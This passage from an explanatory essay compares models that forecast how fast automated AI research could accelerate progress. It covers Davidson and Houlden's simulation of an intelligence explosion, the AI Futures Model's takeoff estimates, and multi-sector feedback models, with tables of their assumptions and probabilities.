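Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of between 7,000 and 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to ten billion because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

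The largest item is also the most doubtful. It applies Chinchilla scaling, a rule for the best ratio of data to size in language models, to a brain with about 10^14 synapses, and assumes that a person takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years. A person surely takes in more than that, and a higher count would shrink the gain. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio may be completely different for a brain.

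Past gains offer little support for such distant limits either. The bottom of their range is a millionfold improvement, but the largest gain they found in Epoch AI's data was a hundredfold increase over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Even the 700-fold figure that Cunningham and colleagues give for 2019 to 2026 is far smaller than a millionfold.

### A typical run of the simulation

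After the initial jump, the change in pace depends on two more inputs, rw and λw, where w is labour's weight. The median of rw is 1.2. The median of λw is 0.3, so doubling AI labour makes progress 1.23 times as fast. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λw) times as long as the last. With β at 0.25, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. But r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

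With every input at its median, the simulation runs as follows:

1. Software has recently doubled about every three months, in units of AI labour. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to 11 days.
2. Progress accelerates for just under five months, until r × w has fallen to one. By then it is about a third faster than it was just after the jump.
3. It then slows. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year and 11 times in the second.
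4. After about two and a half years, software is improving no faster than it does today. More than two-fifths of the possible doublings are still to come.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each recently provided half of AI progress, so eight doublings of software count as one year of overall progress. The first year therefore brings about 4.4 years of overall progress. It would have brought four if software progress had stayed eight times as fast all year. In the median run, nearly all of the explosion comes from the initial jump in speed, and the feedback loop adds less than half a year.

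The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their medians.

| Input | Range | Progress in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 years |
| r × labour's weight | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 years |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress | 6 to 16 | 3.4 to 5.2 years |
| λ × labour's weight | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.5 years |

The feedback loop can therefore matter a great deal, but only if r is well above the median. With r at the top of its range, software reaches its limit in about eight months. The penalty for parallel work hardly matters here, because when r × w is close to one, the pace changes little whatever λ is.

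### Years of progress in one year

To get probabilities, Davidson and Houlden drew all four inputs at random from their ranges and ran the simulation many times.

| Years of overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three took it from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. An intelligence explosion would start from systems that already match top experts at AI research. Making ten years of progress in one year requires returns that stay high and a limit more than ten orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden think making thirty years of progress in one year would probably take a new paradigm that doesn't depend on large increases in effective compute.

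They also ran two variations. In the first, training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, and some of the efficiency gains go towards shortening them. The chance of ten years of progress in one year hardly changes, which makes sense because the pace rises so little in a typical simulation. However, this version sets no minimum length for a training run, whereas Ord would set one. In the second, AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, probably because this version starts further from the limit and with a higher r, before AI systems have used up the easy gains.

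These results fall between two older positions. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI might plausibly go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That is about one year's worth of progress on Davidson and Houlden's conversion.

### Guesses behind the probabilities

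Critics of such forecasts object that equations and simulations make a few people's guesses look authoritative. Two of the estimates of the initial speed-up, for example, draw on a survey of five people. Their average answer for overall progress was fivefold when they were asked directly and 14-fold when they were asked about each source of progress separately.

The interview evidence on compute is no firmer. Researchers told the AI 2027 team that with a tenth of their compute they would progress at 0.6 of their normal speed, while Greenblatt's informal polling suggested 0.4. If σ is 1, the first answer implies a weight for compute of about 0.22 and the second about 0.4.

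Davidson and Houlden concede most of this. They write "garbage in, garbage out", call the model a glorified back-of-the-envelope calculation, and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They describe the distance to the limit in particular as a guess. They also warn that the simulation doesn't model how AI systems would improve software, and that it assumes extra effective compute will keep raising capabilities as much as it has in the past. That assumption may be too optimistic if developers have to spend a lot of compute generating data.

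The 57 per cent is therefore a summary of the ranges that two people chose. Publishing those ranges still has an advantage over stating a bare opinion, because a reader who expects a twofold initial speed-up can see how much that changes the result.

A single guess can change a forecast much more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives an example from the AI Futures Model, where one parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it can move the arrival of AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. METR suspects time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and expects even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give a narrower range.

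### Takeoff in the AI Futures Model

That example concerns when coding becomes fully automated, but the AI Futures Model also predicts what happens afterwards, up to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that beats the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between those people and the median professional. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's inputs, AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence within one year in 26 per cent of simulations and within three years in 43 per cent.

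Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent. He thinks the model leaves out two things that could speed up progress. AI could automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy, and laboratories with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

The most important parameter is how quickly AI systems' research taste improves as effective compute grows. In the median case, taste improves too slowly to produce a singularity on its own. Without extra compute or better coding, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings get faster. Under the assumptions of the earlier model behind AI 2027, each doubling would take about 30 per cent less time than the last, and only 17 per cent of simulations now show a speed-up at least that large. The AI Futures Project attributes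 most of this change to assuming that taste improves more slowly.

The forecasters estimated this rate from how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance on other measures. This evidence is indirect at best, since skill at choosing experiments may improve more slowly than skill at tasks with clear scores.

The model lets compute keep growing, whereas Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds it fixed. A project whose feedback loop fades can still reach superintelligence a few years later with more chips, so very slow takeoffs are less common than they would be with fixed compute.

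The forecasters revised the model in 2026. It now includes the time needed to train a new system before a software improvement takes effect, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. It can also use estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, the kind of measure METR recommended, to predict when coding will be fully automated. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. The percentages above predate these changes.

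Kokotajlo trusts the model's predictions about takeoff less than its predictions about the arrival of automated coding. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about any one parameter.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

The models disagree about whether to consider software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's equation to several research sectors that make one another more productive. For example, better software can speed up chip research, and better chips can run more AI researchers. A second loop is economic, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns in the separate sectors.

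A simple two-sector example shows how this can happen when software alone would not be enough. Suppose AI systems do all software research, and r for software is 0.8. If AI labour rises by 1 per cent, software eventually becomes 0.8 per cent more efficient. That adds only 0.8 per cent to AI labour in the next round, so the loop fades.

Suppose AI also does a little chip research, so that 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.05 per cent to chip research effort. Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistor density give an r of about 5, so chips improve by 5 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Better chips, like better software, make it possible to run more AI researchers. The original 1 per cent increase in AI labour therefore leads to a further increase of 0.8 + 0.25, or 1.05 per cent, and growth accelerates because this is larger than the original increase.

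Reinvested revenue can strengthen the loop further. If each 1 per cent gain in software or chips brings in enough revenue to buy 0.3 per cent more chips, the 1.05 becomes 1.05 × 1.3, or about 1.4.

The result in this example is sensitive to r for chips. If r is 2.5 instead of 5, the two sectors together give only 0.93, and the acceleration then depends on the revenue. r could well fall that far if transistors are close to their physical limits.

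In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. Growth reached a singularity within six years. They found that tasks which resist automation don't change the conclusion if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition is similar.

The six years are best read as a sign of how strong the combined loops are, because a model that reaches infinity has no upper limit on technology. Davidson and Houlden's simulation does have a limit, which eventually stops all progress. Davidson and Houlden worked on both, so the difference comes from the assumptions. Even a loop with a combined strength well above one could take years to show its effect if most of that strength comes from hardware, because new chips need new factories.

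### The models side by side

| Model | What it holds fixed | What limits growth | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's 2023 framework | Nothing; software, hardware and spending can all grow | Effective compute needed to automate the remaining tasks | AGI in 2040, or by the early 2030s with newer data |
| Tadepalli | Compute | The slower of efficiency and capability | Lasting acceleration in 49% of draws |
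| Davidson and Houlden | Compute | Falling r and a limit on software | At least 3 years of progress in one: about 60%; at least 10: about 20% |
| AI Futures Project | No automation of hardware research | Experimental compute and the rate at which taste improves | Automated coding to superintelligence within a year: 26%; within three: 43% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere | Diminishing returns in each sector | Singularity within six years |

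The forecasts start at different points, so their dates are not directly comparable. Davidson and Houlden start when AI can do all AI research. The AI Futures Model starts earlier, when AI can do all the coding but people may still choose the experiments. A three-year takeoff in the AI Futures Model could therefore include a much shorter explosion of the kind Davidson and Houlden describe.

Holding compute fixed also explains little of the difference over a single year. If compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would directly add about half a year of progress to the 4.4 years in Davidson and Houlden's median run. Holding compute fixed matters much more over several years, because by the third year of that run the feedback loop has faded and growth in compute would be contributing at least as much as software.
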